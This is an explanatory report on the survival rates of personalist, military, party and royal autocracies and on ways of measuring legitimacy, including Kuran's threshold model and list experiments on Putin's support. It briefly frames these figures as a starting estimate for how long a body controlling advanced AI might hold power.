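# Legitimacy and the survival of coercive political regimes, and what the record implies for a long-lived body that controls advanced AI

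## What counts as a regime, its survival and its legitimacy?

Autocracies are states whose rulers took or kept power by some means other than fair competition for votes. Political scientists measure how long autocracies last, classify the ways they end, and debate whether popular acceptance helps them last longer or whether force and favors alone keep them in power. Coercive regimes are autocracies that rely mainly on force, or the threat of it, to secure obedience. The main data sets do not separate them from milder autocracies, so most survival figures describe autocracies in general.

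Estimates of how long a regime lasts depend on what counts as its end. The political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz compared the usual measures in *New Data Set* (2014). They found that counting every change of leader as the end understates the stability of autocracies by about half, while counting only a move to democracy overstates their survival by 100 percent.

### Leaders, regimes and spells

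Geddes and colleagues define a regime as the basic rules, formal and informal, that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leaders and policies. They include informal rules because many autocracies keep a democratic constitution for show and pick their leaders some other way. Within a regime, a small circle makes the most important decisions, and the leader needs its support. Geddes and colleagues call this circle the leadership group, but this report uses the more common name, ruling coalition.

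A regime in this sense can outlive its leader. When Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, replaced him and the same group went on ruling by the same rules. A regime breaks down when those rules end, whether a democracy or a new autocracy follows. From 1946 to 2010, only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies brought the regime down, and more than half of the breakdowns led to another autocracy.

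Iran is the standard illustration. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy there in 1925, and his son Mohammad Reza succeeded him in 1941. The revolution of 1979 put clerics in power, and they arrested most of the shah's powerful officials who were still in the country. A new elite made up of clergy and commanders of the Revolutionary Guard, a military force separate from the regular army, took over decision-making under a supreme leader. The first was Ruhollah Khomeini, followed in 1989 by Ali Khamenei. Geddes and colleagues count no democratic interval in all that time. They discount the elected government of the early 1950s because the shah could still appoint and dismiss governments at will. The table compares Iran's record with the typical lengths they report for autocracies since 1946.

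| Measure | What ends it | Iran since 1925 | Typical length among autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's tenure | The leader loses office | Five leaders; Ali Khamenei held office from 1989 to 2026 | About 7 years on average |
| Regime's duration | The basic rules change | Two regimes: the monarchy (1925–1979) and the Islamic Republic (since 1979) | Median of 14 years |
| Spell of autocracy | The country becomes a democracy | One spell of a century | Median of 23 or 28 years, depending on the source |

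Confusing these measures can produce a wrong finding. Adam Przeworski and his coauthors, in *Democracy and Development* (2000), concluded that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. But they worked with spells, and a spell does not end when a crisis replaces one dictatorial regime with another. Geddes and colleagues reply that the book showed only that crises do not make democratization more likely.

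Iran has since become a harder case. On February 28, 2026, a strike killed Ali Khamenei and about 40 other senior officials. According to CBS News' *Iran names new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, Iranian state media reports*, the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, then chose his son Mojtaba as the third supreme leader since 1979. A coder would record this as a change of leader within a continuing regime, since the constitution assigns the choice to the Assembly. The informal rules are less clear. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026) reports that the new leader has not appeared in public since he took office, that the president has spoken of difficulty communicating with him, and that the Revolutionary Guards have gained influence. If the Guards now choose leaders and set policy, then on the definition above the regime of 1979 has ended, even though every title and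 every article of the constitution is still in place. Nobody outside Tehran can settle that at present, and many codings of secretive governments are uncertain for the same reason.

### Four types of autocracy

Geddes and colleagues sort autocracies by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and other senior appointments, and the security forces. In a personalist regime one person controls all three, as Muammar Qaddafi did in Libya. In a military regime the officer corps controls them, and other officers can constrain the leader. Bolivia had such a regime from 1969 to 1971, when a junta of senior commanders governed. In a party regime a ruling party has control. Mexico's dominant party passed the presidency from a general, Manuel Ávila Camacho, to a civilian lawyer, Miguel Alemán, and stayed in power. In a monarchy a royal family has control, as in Iran under the Pahlavis.

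Scholars disagree most about the line between military and personalist rule. José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland test for military rule by asking whether the ruler has ever served in the armed forces, so they count the government of Idi Amin, a general who seized power in Uganda in 1971, as military. Geddes and colleagues code it as personalist because Amin shut most of the army out of decisions. Their criteria include who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had fellow officers killed or jailed. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland's test yields more than twice as many years of military rule.

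Real governments also mix the types. The full scheme includes hybrids, a category for oligarchies such as South Africa before 1994, where elections were competitive but the law excluded most of the population, and another for elected governments that the military steers from behind the scenes. For most comparisons Geddes and colleagues fold these into the four main types, so a figure for "party regimes" usually includes some party-personalist mixtures like Mubarak's Egypt. Other scholars doubt that personalism is a type at all. CDDRL, a research center at Stanford University, leaves it out of its *Autocracies of the World* data because it holds that any autocracy can be more or less personalist. Joseph Wright, one of Geddes's colleagues, moved some way in that direction. *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* treats party dominance, military rule and personalism as three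 dimensions on which the same regime can rise or fall over time. The types are still useful for counting, but a regime can drift from one toward another without any date to mark the change.

The regime types do not measure cruelty. On Polity, a widely used index that scores countries from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic), monarchies typically score lowest, while personalist and military regimes score somewhat higher than the rest. A finding about personalist regimes is therefore about concentrated control, and by itself is little evidence of how much force the ruler uses.

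### The two main data sets

The *Autocratic Regime Data Set*, built by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, lists 280 autocratic regimes in 122 countries with more than a million people between 1946 and 2010, covering 4,587 country-years (one country observed for one year). A regime starts when an executive takes power undemocratically, when an elected government changes the rules to limit competition, or when the military bars a popular party from elections or dictates important policies. It ends when someone outside the incumbent's camp wins a competitive election and takes office, when force removes the government and different rules follow, or when the ruling group itself markedly changes who can lead or make policy. A coup ends the regime only if it changes the ruling coalition, for example from officers of one ethnic group to officers of another; if the new ruler comes from the old one's inner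 circle, only the leader has changed. Coders supply facts, such as how the regime fell and how many people died, and the three scholars interpret them.

Historical Regimes Data goes back much further, covering 197 polities from 1789 to 2016. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) presented it with more than 1,900 regimes, and the version published in 2020 has more than 2,000. The dataset includes democracies and colonies, dates most beginnings and ends to the day, and sorts the endings into 14 categories. The most common are coups and transformations guided by incumbents. Its definition of a regime is nearly the same as the one above, but its threshold for a change is lower. For example, extending the vote from men to all adults ends a regime if elections were already competitive, but lowering the voting age from 20 to 18 does not.

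That lower threshold matters more than the shared definition. In the country-years that both projects cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes. Geddes and colleagues treat the Iranian monarchy as one regime. Djuve and colleagues split it into three, with breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of August 1953 that removed the elected prime minister Mohammad Mosaddeq. They also count the weeks between the shah's flight in January 1979 and the declaration of the Islamic Republic in April as a separate regime. Both codings are defensible, but regimes look shorter-lived in the data from Djuve and colleagues simply because they record more endings, so failure rates from the two sources are not directly comparable.

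### Two senses of legitimacy

People usually call a government legitimate when they approve of it, or at least think it deserves obedience. In this normative sense, a "legitimate autocracy" strikes many people as a contradiction. The German sociologist Max Weber asked instead whether people believe that their rulers have a right to rule, regardless of whether they deserve it. Even a monstrous government can be legitimate in this descriptive sense. Weber was interested in the beliefs of the officials and soldiers who carry out orders as well as those of the population, which matters for any regime that depends on a small staff.

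The political theorist David Beetham criticized this approach in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). If legitimacy is only a belief, he argued, a government can make itself legitimate with good enough propaganda. He proposed that power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, rulers and ruled share the values that justify those rules, and the ruled express consent through their actions. Beetham meant this as a tool for social science, not a universal moral standard, but it brings back the normative question of whether power can be justified to the people under it. Weber asks only whether those people believe it is rightful.

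The objection has merit, particularly where a state controls what its citizens hear. But a study of survival should use the descriptive sense, because it tests the causal claim that people who believe a regime has a right to rule may obey it more readily, and that their obedience may keep it in power. If legitimacy also required the regime to be justified, the test would mix the observer's moral judgment into the cause. From here on, legitimacy means the belief among the ruled, or among the rulers' own staff, that the regime has a right to rule.

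Even the descriptive sense covers two attitudes. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, takes the distinction between them from the political scientist David Easton. Specific support means that people back the regime because it delivers growth, order or security. Diffuse support means that they back it for what it is or stands for, and can come from ideology, religion, nationalism, tradition or a leader's charisma. Mexico's ruling party drew on specific support when it won votes in years of economic growth, and it lost the presidency in 2000 when younger voters who did not remember those years voted against it. Only diffuse support comes close to a belief in the regime's right to rule. Someone who backs a government for its growth rate may have no view about that right, and may stop backing the government in the first recession.

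Gerschewski also defines legitimation broadly, so that it can aim at active consent, passive obedience or "mere toleration". That is too broad for testing whether belief prolongs rule, because people also obey or tolerate a regime out of fear. In the narrower sense, legitimation is whatever a regime says and does to produce the belief that it has a right to rule. Co-optation binds useful or dangerous people to the regime with offices, money or influence. Repression is the use or threat of physical sanctions against people or organizations, to punish them for what they have done and deter them from doing more. In Gerschewski's theory, every stable autocracy rests on three pillars: legitimation, co-optation and repression.

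### The arithmetic of survival

The annual failure rate, h, is the probability that a regime standing at the start of a year ends during it. To last two years a regime must get through the first and then the second, so its chance is (1 − h) × (1 − h). If h stays the same every year, the chance of lasting t years, the survival probability, is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

The counts above give a rough h for all autocracies. Geddes and colleagues list 280 regimes, of which 54 were still in power in 2010, so about 226 ended over 4,587 country-years, or close to 5 percent a year. With h = 0.05, a regime has a 60 percent chance of lasting 10 years, 49 percent of lasting 14 (which fits the median duration of 14 years in the table), 8 percent of lasting 50, and 0.6 percent of lasting a century.

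The formula assumes that the yearly risk, h, is constant, and this simplification causes the largest errors over long periods. The risk differs between eras. Djuve and colleagues find that between 1 and 5 percent of the world's regimes broke down in any given year from 1880 to the First World War, compared with about 20 percent in the revolutionary year 1848. The risk can also change over a regime's life, and their statistical models let it vary with the time since the last change of regime. When h varies, the chance that a regime survives a period is the product of its chances of surviving each year.

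An average failure rate can also mislead when regimes differ in risk. Suppose half of all regimes face a 10 percent risk of failure each year and the other half 1 percent. The average risk at the start is 5.5 percent, and putting that into the formula predicts that about 0.3 percent of regimes would last a century, but 18 percent would, nearly all of them from the low-risk half. The failure rate among the survivors also falls over time because the fragile regimes have gone, even though no single regime has become safer. Projecting a regime's survival over a century therefore requires knowing which kind of regime it is, and an average over all autocracies is a poor substitute.

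People who fear that a state, a company or a small group could gain lasting control of the most capable AI systems consult this literature for evidence on how long rulers whom nobody can vote out keep power and what removes them. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI safety, lists the Geddes, Wright and Frantz data as relevant to concentrated power and to lock-in, an arrangement of power that later generations cannot undo. No regime in either data set had advanced AI, so the historical rates are only a starting estimate for a body that controls it, to be adjusted for any ways AI changes how regimes fail.

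## How long do personalist, military, party and royal regimes last?

Roughly one autocratic regime in twenty ended each year between 1946 and 2010, but the risk varied widely by regime type. Geddes and colleagues put the annual failure rate at about 2 percent for monarchies and about 13 percent for military regimes. Personalist and party regimes fall between those figures, and their rates can be estimated from the typical durations that Geddes and colleagues report.

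If a regime's risk of failing is the same every year, a median duration of m years implies a yearly failure rate of 1 − 0.5^(1/m). Military and personalist regimes taken together lasted a median of eight years, which implies a rate of about 8 percent. Military regimes failed faster than that, so personalist regimes presumably failed more slowly, at about 6.5 percent a year if military regimes made up a third of the combined group and about 5 percent if they made up half. Party regimes lasted much longer. Geddes and colleagues find that the durations of party regimes and monarchies resemble those of whole spells of autocracy. The median spell in Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland's data is 23 years, which implies a failure rate of about 3 percent a year.

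This ranking is older than the data set. Geddes's *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999) used differences between types of autocracy to explain why they took different paths to democracy. Beatriz Magaloni's *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* built on Geddes's argument that party autocracies are more resilient than military and personalist ones. But average durations from the 1999 classification are not comparable with the rates above, because that classification left out monarchies and every autocracy that lasted less than three years. Leaving out the shortest regimes raises any average, probably most for military regimes.

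The rates also don't cover recent years. The published analysis ends in 2010, so it misses the Arab Spring, apart from a few tentative forecasts, and everything since. The Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg distributes a version of *Autocratic Regime Data* that dates from June 2014.

### Survival over 10, 50 and 100 years

The table converts the rates into survival probabilities, again assuming a constant yearly risk. The rates for monarchies and military regimes are as reported, and those for party and personalist regimes are the estimates above.

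| Regime type | Annual failure rate | Half have ended after | Chance of lasting 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | About 2% | 34 years | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| Party | About 3% (estimate) | 23 years | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| Personalist | 5–8% (estimate) | 8–14 years | 43–60% | 1.5–8% | 0.02–0.6% |
| Military | About 13% | 5 years | 25% | Under 0.1% | About 1 in a million |

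Small differences in a regime's yearly risk of ending matter much more over a century than over a decade. Raising that risk from 2 to 3 percent lowers the chance of lasting 10 years from 82 to 74 percent, but it cuts the chance of lasting 100 years by more than half.

The figure for monarchies is uncertain because it rests on only 19 regimes, of which 12 collapsed and seven were still in power. Twelve collapses are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1 percent to about 3.5 percent a year, which would give a monarchy a chance of lasting a century of 37 percent at the lower rate and 3 percent at the higher. Geddes and colleagues draw few conclusions about the end of monarchies for the same reason.

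The 100-year column also extrapolates beyond the evidence, since Geddes and colleagues observed failures over only 65 years. It assumes that a regime is as likely to fail in its eightieth year as in its eighth, and whether risk changes with age is a separate question. The 10-year column is much more reliable, because hundreds of regimes had the chance to last that long.

### Leaders fall more often than regimes

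Geddes and colleagues also compare how often regimes end with how often leaders lose office, leaving out leaders who died naturally or fell to a foreign invasion. In monarchies, about 5 percent of leaders lose power in a given year, while about 2 percent of regimes end. In military regimes, between 16 and 20 percent of leaders lose power in a given year, depending on the source, while 13 percent of regimes end. Party leaders lose power slightly more often than monarchs, but the gap between the leader and regime rates is wider than in monarchies. In personalist regimes, the two rates are nearly the same.

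Dividing the rate at which regimes end by the rate at which leaders lose power gives a rough estimate of how often a regime ends when its leader does. The ratio is about two-fifths for monarchies, between two-thirds and four-fifths for military regimes, and close to one for personalist regimes. These estimates are somewhat too high, because a regime can also end while its leader stays, as when a military junta sets up one-party rule and keeps governing.

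Military regimes lose a leader about every five or six years and survive only a minority of those crises. Personalist regimes seldom survive the ouster of their ruler, though Haiti under the Duvaliers, where power passed from father to son, was an exception. Monarchies and party regimes have fewer such crises and survive most of them. Estimating how long a regime will last therefore requires knowing how often its leaders fall and whether it can replace them. A leader's time in office is a poor guide to either.

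Across all autocracies, only about 45 percent of leadership changes bring the regime down, and more than half of regime breakdowns lead to another autocracy. As a result, fewer than a quarter of leadership changes end in democracy.

### What follows a breakdown

What replaces a fallen regime depends partly on its type. Military regimes were the only type more likely to be followed by democracy than by another autocracy. Personalist regimes were the least likely to give way to democracy, and party regimes came in between. Democracy became a more common outcome everywhere after 1990, but the order of the types stayed the same. About two-thirds of the party regimes that broke down in that period gave way to democracy, as did about half of the personalist ones. Nepal's was the only monarchy to give way to democracy. The fall of the monarchies in Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan led to long civil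 wars.

Geddes and colleagues call a regime breakdown coerced if it came through a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion, and uncoerced if it came through an election or a rule change by insiders. Fewer than one in five coerced breakdowns led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of uncoerced ones. Force ended more than 80 percent of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60 percent of the party regimes, while military regimes more often negotiated their exit.

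Rulers have personal reasons to resist negotiation. After losing power, 69 percent of leaders in personalist regimes faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 percent in party regimes. Leaders escaped punishment in 60 percent of transitions to democracy but only 27 percent of transitions to another autocracy. After transitions to democracy, only 36 percent of personalist leaders escaped punishment, compared with 80 percent of party leaders.

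None of these comparisons holds other conditions constant. Personalist rule may destroy the parties, courts and professional armies that a democracy needs, or it may arise in countries that never had them. Geddes and colleagues say their figures cannot distinguish between these explanations or rule out a third, that personalist leaders refuse to negotiate. It is also unclear whether peaceful exits help democracy or whether rulers leave peacefully only where democracy already has good prospects.

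### How regimes have ended since 1789

The post-1945 record covers one unusual period, in which two superpowers competed for clients and dozens of colonies became independent. Djuve and colleagues go back to the French Revolution and include democracies as well as autocracies. The most common single cause of breakdown in their data is "other guided transformation", in which those in power change the rules themselves, for example by turning a monarchy into a republic, changing the rules of succession, or granting a colony self-rule. Military coups are almost as common, and counting coups by other groups, such as royal relatives or party members, makes coups the most common cause.

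Each cause has had its own high points:

- Coups peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, but they were also frequent in the 1840s, 1850s and 1930s.
- Uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, and they had climbed back almost to those levels in the decade before 2016.
- Wars between states ended the most regimes in the Napoleonic period and around the end of the Second World War.
- Liberalization by incumbents peaked around the end of the Cold War, with earlier high points in the 1820s and 1860s.

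Djuve and colleagues also used a statistical method that divides a series into periods with different averages to find when the overall rate of breakdown shifted. The best fit has four shifts, which mark out two long waves of breakdown, from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995. Breakdown was less common between the waves and after 1995, so a regime's chance of surviving a decade has depended a good deal on the decade. About three-quarters of the years that Geddes and colleagues used to calculate their rates fall in the second wave, so those rates may overstate the risk in calmer periods.

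The calm since 1995 may not last. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig's *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?* raised the possibility of a new wave after Omar al-Bashir's 30-year rule in Sudan and Abdelaziz Bouteflika's rule in Algeria both ended in April 2019.

The way regimes end has also changed. Djuve (2021), in *Regime Transitions Revisited*, finds that incumbents have led more than half of all regime changes since the mid-1990s. Some of these were moves to democracy, but others strengthened the ruler. One of Djuve's examples is the 1996 constitutional amendments with which Alexander Lukashenko consolidated personal rule in Belarus. This counts as the end of a regime, although Lukashenko stayed in charge with more power. Estimates of how long a ruler or ruling group can keep control should leave such cases out of the failure rate, or at least count them separately.

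Regimes vary widely in how long they last. The Tokugawa shogunate, a line of military rulers in Japan, lasted from 1615 to 1868, while General Alberto Natusch's regime in Bolivia lasted 16 days in 1979. Countries also vary in how often their regimes change. Russia went 105 years without a regime change, from the assassination of Tsar Paul I in 1801 to a partial liberalization in 1906, while Mexico had 25 regime changes between 1821 and 1867.

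### Income, growth and partial democracy

Djuve and colleagues also tested whether average income, economic growth and the level of democracy affect a regime's risk of breaking down. They used a logit model, a type of regression that estimates the odds of an event, to predict whether a country's regime would end in the following year. The model adjusts for population, region, year and the time since the last regime change.

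Regimes in richer countries were less likely to end. Each doubling of income per person was associated with about 16 percent lower odds of breakdown in the data since 1946, and about 12 percent lower odds in the data since 1789. When Djuve and colleagues compared each country only with itself over time, the estimate shrank slightly and became too imprecise to rule out no effect. Part of the association therefore comes from comparing rich countries with poor ones, and other differences between those countries may explain it.

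Slow or negative growth was also associated with more breakdowns, and this held in the comparison within countries. A recession can hurt a regime by angering the public, leaving less money for supporters, and helping opponents coordinate, since everyone notices it at once.

Djuve and colleagues found that regimes between full autocracy and full democracy were the most likely to fall. They measured democracy with V-Dem's Polyarchy index, which runs from 0 to 1. In their model for the years since 1946, the risk peaks at about 0.35, where the odds of breakdown are about five times those at the bottom of the scale. In their model for the whole period since 1789, the peak odds are only about twice those at the bottom. One proposed explanation is that half-open regimes repress too little to deter their opponents and offer them too little influence to satisfy them.

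That finding needs some caution, because a regime already in trouble may relax its rules to buy time, which moves it toward the middle of the index shortly before it falls. Its weakness then causes the partial democracy. Djuve and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring democracy a year before the breakdown, but many regimes take longer than a year to fall.

Each of the three conditions predicts some kinds of ending better than others. Low income is most closely linked to uprisings, and each doubling of income goes with about 37 percent lower odds of one. Slow growth predicts coups and uprisings but not changes that incumbents guide. Partial democracy predicts coups and guided changes. None of the three clearly predicts defeat in war. The links are clearest between 1913 and 1995. In the wave from 1798 to 1881, none of the three is statistically significant.

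Researchers have begun to use these conditions for forecasting. *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, a 2025 conference paper, takes the predictors of Djuve and colleagues as its baseline and forecasts the risk of breakdown in every country over the next three years. Forecasting over a century is much harder, because nobody knows what a country's income, growth or institutions will be 50 years from now.

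### What the durations depend on

The largest uncertainty in the survival table comes from deciding what counts as a new regime. Djuve and colleagues count nearly twice as many regimes as Geddes and colleagues in the same country-years (925 against 487), so the average regime in their data lasts only about half as long. If that doubled the failure rate of monarchies from 2 to 4 percent a year, their chance of lasting a century would drop from 13 percent to less than 2 percent. This is an illustration, not a corrected estimate, and the effect would differ by regime type. But coding differences alone could plausibly change the yearly rate by a factor of two.

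The longer units of Geddes and colleagues are better for studying how long a ruling group can hold on to power, while the finer divisions of Djuve and colleagues are better for studying how long the terms of rule stay the same. Djuve concedes that most such thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and argues for judging each event on its own evidence.

Missed regime changes may also make older regimes look longer-lived than they were. Djuve and colleagues warn that they may have missed some in small countries and early periods for lack of detailed sources. A second coder who checked Bolivia missed two coups of the 1930s that the original coder had found in a single book. Their coders mostly identified the same events, though.

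The findings about causes are more robust than the durations. Djuve and colleagues ran the same model on both codings, using the same 7,246 country-years, and found that the estimated effects of income, growth and partial democracy had the same sign in each.

The data give no final lifespan for the 54 autocracies that were still in power in 2010. Averaging only the regimes that had ended would leave out some of the most durable ones and make autocracies look shorter-lived than they are. The annual failure rate avoids this problem because it counts a surviving regime's years in power without counting a failure.

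The data are biased in the opposite direction for regimes that began before 1946, because they include only those that survived until then. Averaging their full lifespans would therefore make such regimes look too durable. Geddes and colleagues note that the number of monarchies has been steady for about 50 years, which reflects the durability of those that survived the first decades after the war.

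Foreign support complicates the comparison between types. Geddes and colleagues attribute much of the rise and fall of party and military regimes to the United States and the Soviet Union, which backed friendly dictatorships during the Cold War. The number of party regimes fell by about half when the Cold War ended. Of the 16 communist countries that existed in 1988, five broke up or disappeared within a few years, one collapsed into rule by warlords, five became democracies, and only five kept their communist regimes.

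At a failure rate of 3 percent a year, about two of those 16 regimes would have ended in four years. In fact, 11 ended within a few years. The formula assumes that regimes fail independently, but regimes that rely on the same patron or ideology can fail together. An average over 65 years, most of them before the Soviet collapse, does not show that risk.

Today's party regimes also differ from most of those behind the 3 percent estimate. Magaloni observes that hegemonic-party autocracies, where other parties may compete but the ruling party reliably wins, have replaced single-party and military dictatorships as the most common form. Geddes and colleagues find that personalist regimes have become about as common as party regimes. If personalist regimes really do fail at a higher rate, this shift would make the average autocracy more fragile than it was during the Cold War.

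The hardest problem is that how long a regime lasts may determine how it is classified. A general who takes power in a coup begins as one officer among several. If a rival faction overthrows him and his fellow rulers within two years, the regime counts as military and short-lived. If he survives long enough to push the other officers aside, it may count as personalist, and his years in power count toward that type. This sorting could produce some of the gap in duration between military and personalist regimes even if the two forms of rule were equally stable.

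It is similarly unclear how much ruling parties prolong regimes. Parties may help regimes last by binding insiders to them, but a ruler who already feels secure is also better able to build a strong party. A broad support coalition could also make a party easier to build and keep the regime in power. V-Dem, the research project in Gothenburg that built the democracy index, reports that regimes with larger support coalitions have survived significantly longer since 1789, across types of regime. If a broad coalition has both effects, it accounts for part of the advantage of party regimes, and creating a party without that support would add fewer years than the table suggests.

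## How can anyone tell whether people under a coercive regime accept it?

The obvious way to find out whether people accept a regime is to ask them. In monthly polls by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 85 to 87 percent of respondents approved of Vladimir Putin's activities in 2024 (IStories, 2024). But the Russian government prosecutes dissent, so some respondents may have said they approved because it was safer.

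Behavior is no easier to interpret. In an essay from the late 1970s, the Czech playwright Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window. He might believe it, but more likely he puts it up because he always has, because everyone else does, and because refusing could mean trouble. Neither an observer nor the government that sent out the slogans can tell from the windows who believes them and who is acting from fear, habit or the lack of an alternative.

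### Kuran's model

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran centers a theory of revolution on the gap between a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference, the position they show to others. Preference falsification is publicly stating support one does not privately feel.

In the model, political positions lie on a line from 0, the government's program, to 1, the opposition's. Each citizen has a private preference x somewhere on the line and must side publicly with the government or the opposition. Two considerations decide the choice. One is reputation: each side rewards its supporters, and the rewards grow with its share of support. The other is integrity, because people suffer when they misrepresent themselves, and suffer more the further their public position is from their private one. If a citizen expects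 a share S of the population to back the opposition, the two options are worth

government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

opposition: F(S) + N(x)

where f and F are the reputational rewards and N is the satisfaction of being true to oneself. The citizen joins the opposition once F(S) − f(1 − S) is greater than N(1 − x) − N(x). The first difference grows as S grows, so a citizen who stays loyal while the opposition looks small may switch when it looks large, and the more a citizen privately favors the opposition, the earlier the switch comes.

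These formulas leave out the benefit of changing the government. One person's support hardly affects the result, so Kuran assumes that people weigh only what they personally gain or lose. Someone can therefore rationally cheer a government in public every day while wanting it gone. The integrity term also explains why the shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once in 1978. Those who privately preferred him most held out longest, some at great risk.

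### Ten citizens

The point at which a person switches is their threshold. Granovetter (1978) had already used thresholds to explain riots, defining a person's threshold as the proportion of the group they would have to see join before joining themselves. The consequences are easiest to see in a town of ten people, where each person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins.

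| Town | Thresholds of its ten citizens | Average | Protesters in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| C | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 | 1 |

In town A, one citizen protests alone, and nobody else joins because each is waiting for at least two people to protest first. Town B differs only in its second citizen, who is waiting for one person instead of two. That citizen joins the first, the two of them bring out the third, and so on until all ten are protesting. The average number of protesters a citizen waits for is nearly the same in both towns.

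Town C is much closer to revolt than town B, yet it is as quiet as town A. Kuran likewise argues that greater discontent can create the conditions for a revolution but cannot start one by itself, because the penalties for going first may keep even the angriest people silent. A change in expectations can start one. If a false rumor convinced people in town A or C that two others were already protesting, at least three would protest, and the rest would follow.

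Kuran also proposes a measure of how explosive a quiet society is, which he calls its revolutionary potential. It is the size of the possible jump in the opposition's support minus the size of the push needed to start it. Two societies where nobody backs the opposition look equally calm, but their potentials can differ. If support in one would climb to 100 percent once people expected it to pass 20 percent, its potential is 0.8. If support in the other would climb to only 80 percent, and only after expectations passed 50 percent, its potential is 0.3.

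Kuran's model also gives a lieutenant stationed in the capital more weight than a peasant in a remote region, so a small but influential minority can carry out a revolution. A national poll counts everyone equally, so it could miss a loss of belief among the officers and officials who matter most.

### Iran in 1978 and Eastern Europe in 1989

Kuran's main evidence is that the people with the most to lose failed to see revolutions coming. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Khomeini, who was publicly predicting the monarchy's collapse, told close associates that the shah would survive. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him after his French visa ran out.

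Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. It argues that East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments, which misled everyone, including each other, about the chance of a successful uprising and made governments they despised look invincible. Some of those governments studied public opinion but guarded the results. Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on the subject carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

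East Germany came closest to the town in the example. It had seen no mass demonstrations since 1953. Then, as Lohmann recounts, people in Leipzig demonstrated on 13 consecutive Mondays from September 25, 1989. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on November 6, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. Because the protests had a fixed time and place, people who stayed home could see how many others had gone and judge whether that was enough for them to join.

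Eastern Europeans had protested before 1989, so what was new that year may have been that their governments did not defend themselves by force, as China's had a few months earlier. Kuran's model allows for this, since weaker penalties for protest lower everyone's threshold for joining. But if that was the main change, the cause lay mostly with the rulers, and hidden opinion mattered less than the theory suggests.

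The theory is also hard to test. It predicts that revolutions will keep surprising people, so a surprise confirms it, and Kuran himself notes that historians can always find grievances to explain a regime's fall afterwards. A better test would measure private opinion while the regime is still in power.

### How a list experiment works

Researchers usually use a list experiment, in which they split a sample at random into two groups. One group sees a list of, for example, three politicians, and each person says how many they support, but not which ones. The other group sees the same list plus one sensitive name. Because the split is random, the difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who support the added name.

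Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Is Putin's popularity real?*. Levada ran their experiments in January and March 2015, each with a nationally representative sample of about 1,600 people. One control list named the leaders of three opposition parties that the Kremlin tolerates. In January, people who saw only those names supported 1.11 of them on average, and people who also saw Putin's name supported 1.92. The difference, 0.81, implies that 81 percent supported Putin, compared with 86 percent when the interviewer asked directly. A second list, with Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin as the control names, gave 79 percent. Frye and colleagues concluded that most of Putin's support was sincere.

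This protection makes the estimates less precise. The margin of error was about 2 points for the direct answers and about 10 for the list estimates, so an experiment of this size can't detect a small amount of lying.

### Putin's popularity after 2020

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, repeated the experiments between November 2020 and June 2022, a period that included the arrest of opposition leader Alexei Navalny and the first months of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The gap between support measured by direct questions and by list experiments was much wider than before. Taken at face value, the 2021 results put Putin's support below 50 percent.

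They also ran placebo lists, which added Fidel Castro, Brezhnev, or Pavel Grudinin, a former Communist Party presidential candidate, because Russians have little reason to be cautious about these men. If people answer direct questions about them honestly, the lists should give the same figures as the direct questions.

| Person and date | Direct answer | List estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
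| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% | 5–7 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% | 21–29 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 23–40% | 14–31 |

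The lists showed less support than direct questions did for Castro and Brezhnev, by about as much as for Putin. Frye and colleagues think the method is more likely to have produced this gap than Russians being as afraid to disown Castro as their own president. They call the problem artificial deflation, an undercount that grows as the list gets longer. If fear explained the gap, Russians must also have felt free to say they backed Navalny just after his arrest, because the list found no hidden support for him. If the lists undercount Navalny too, he was more popular than the polls suggested.

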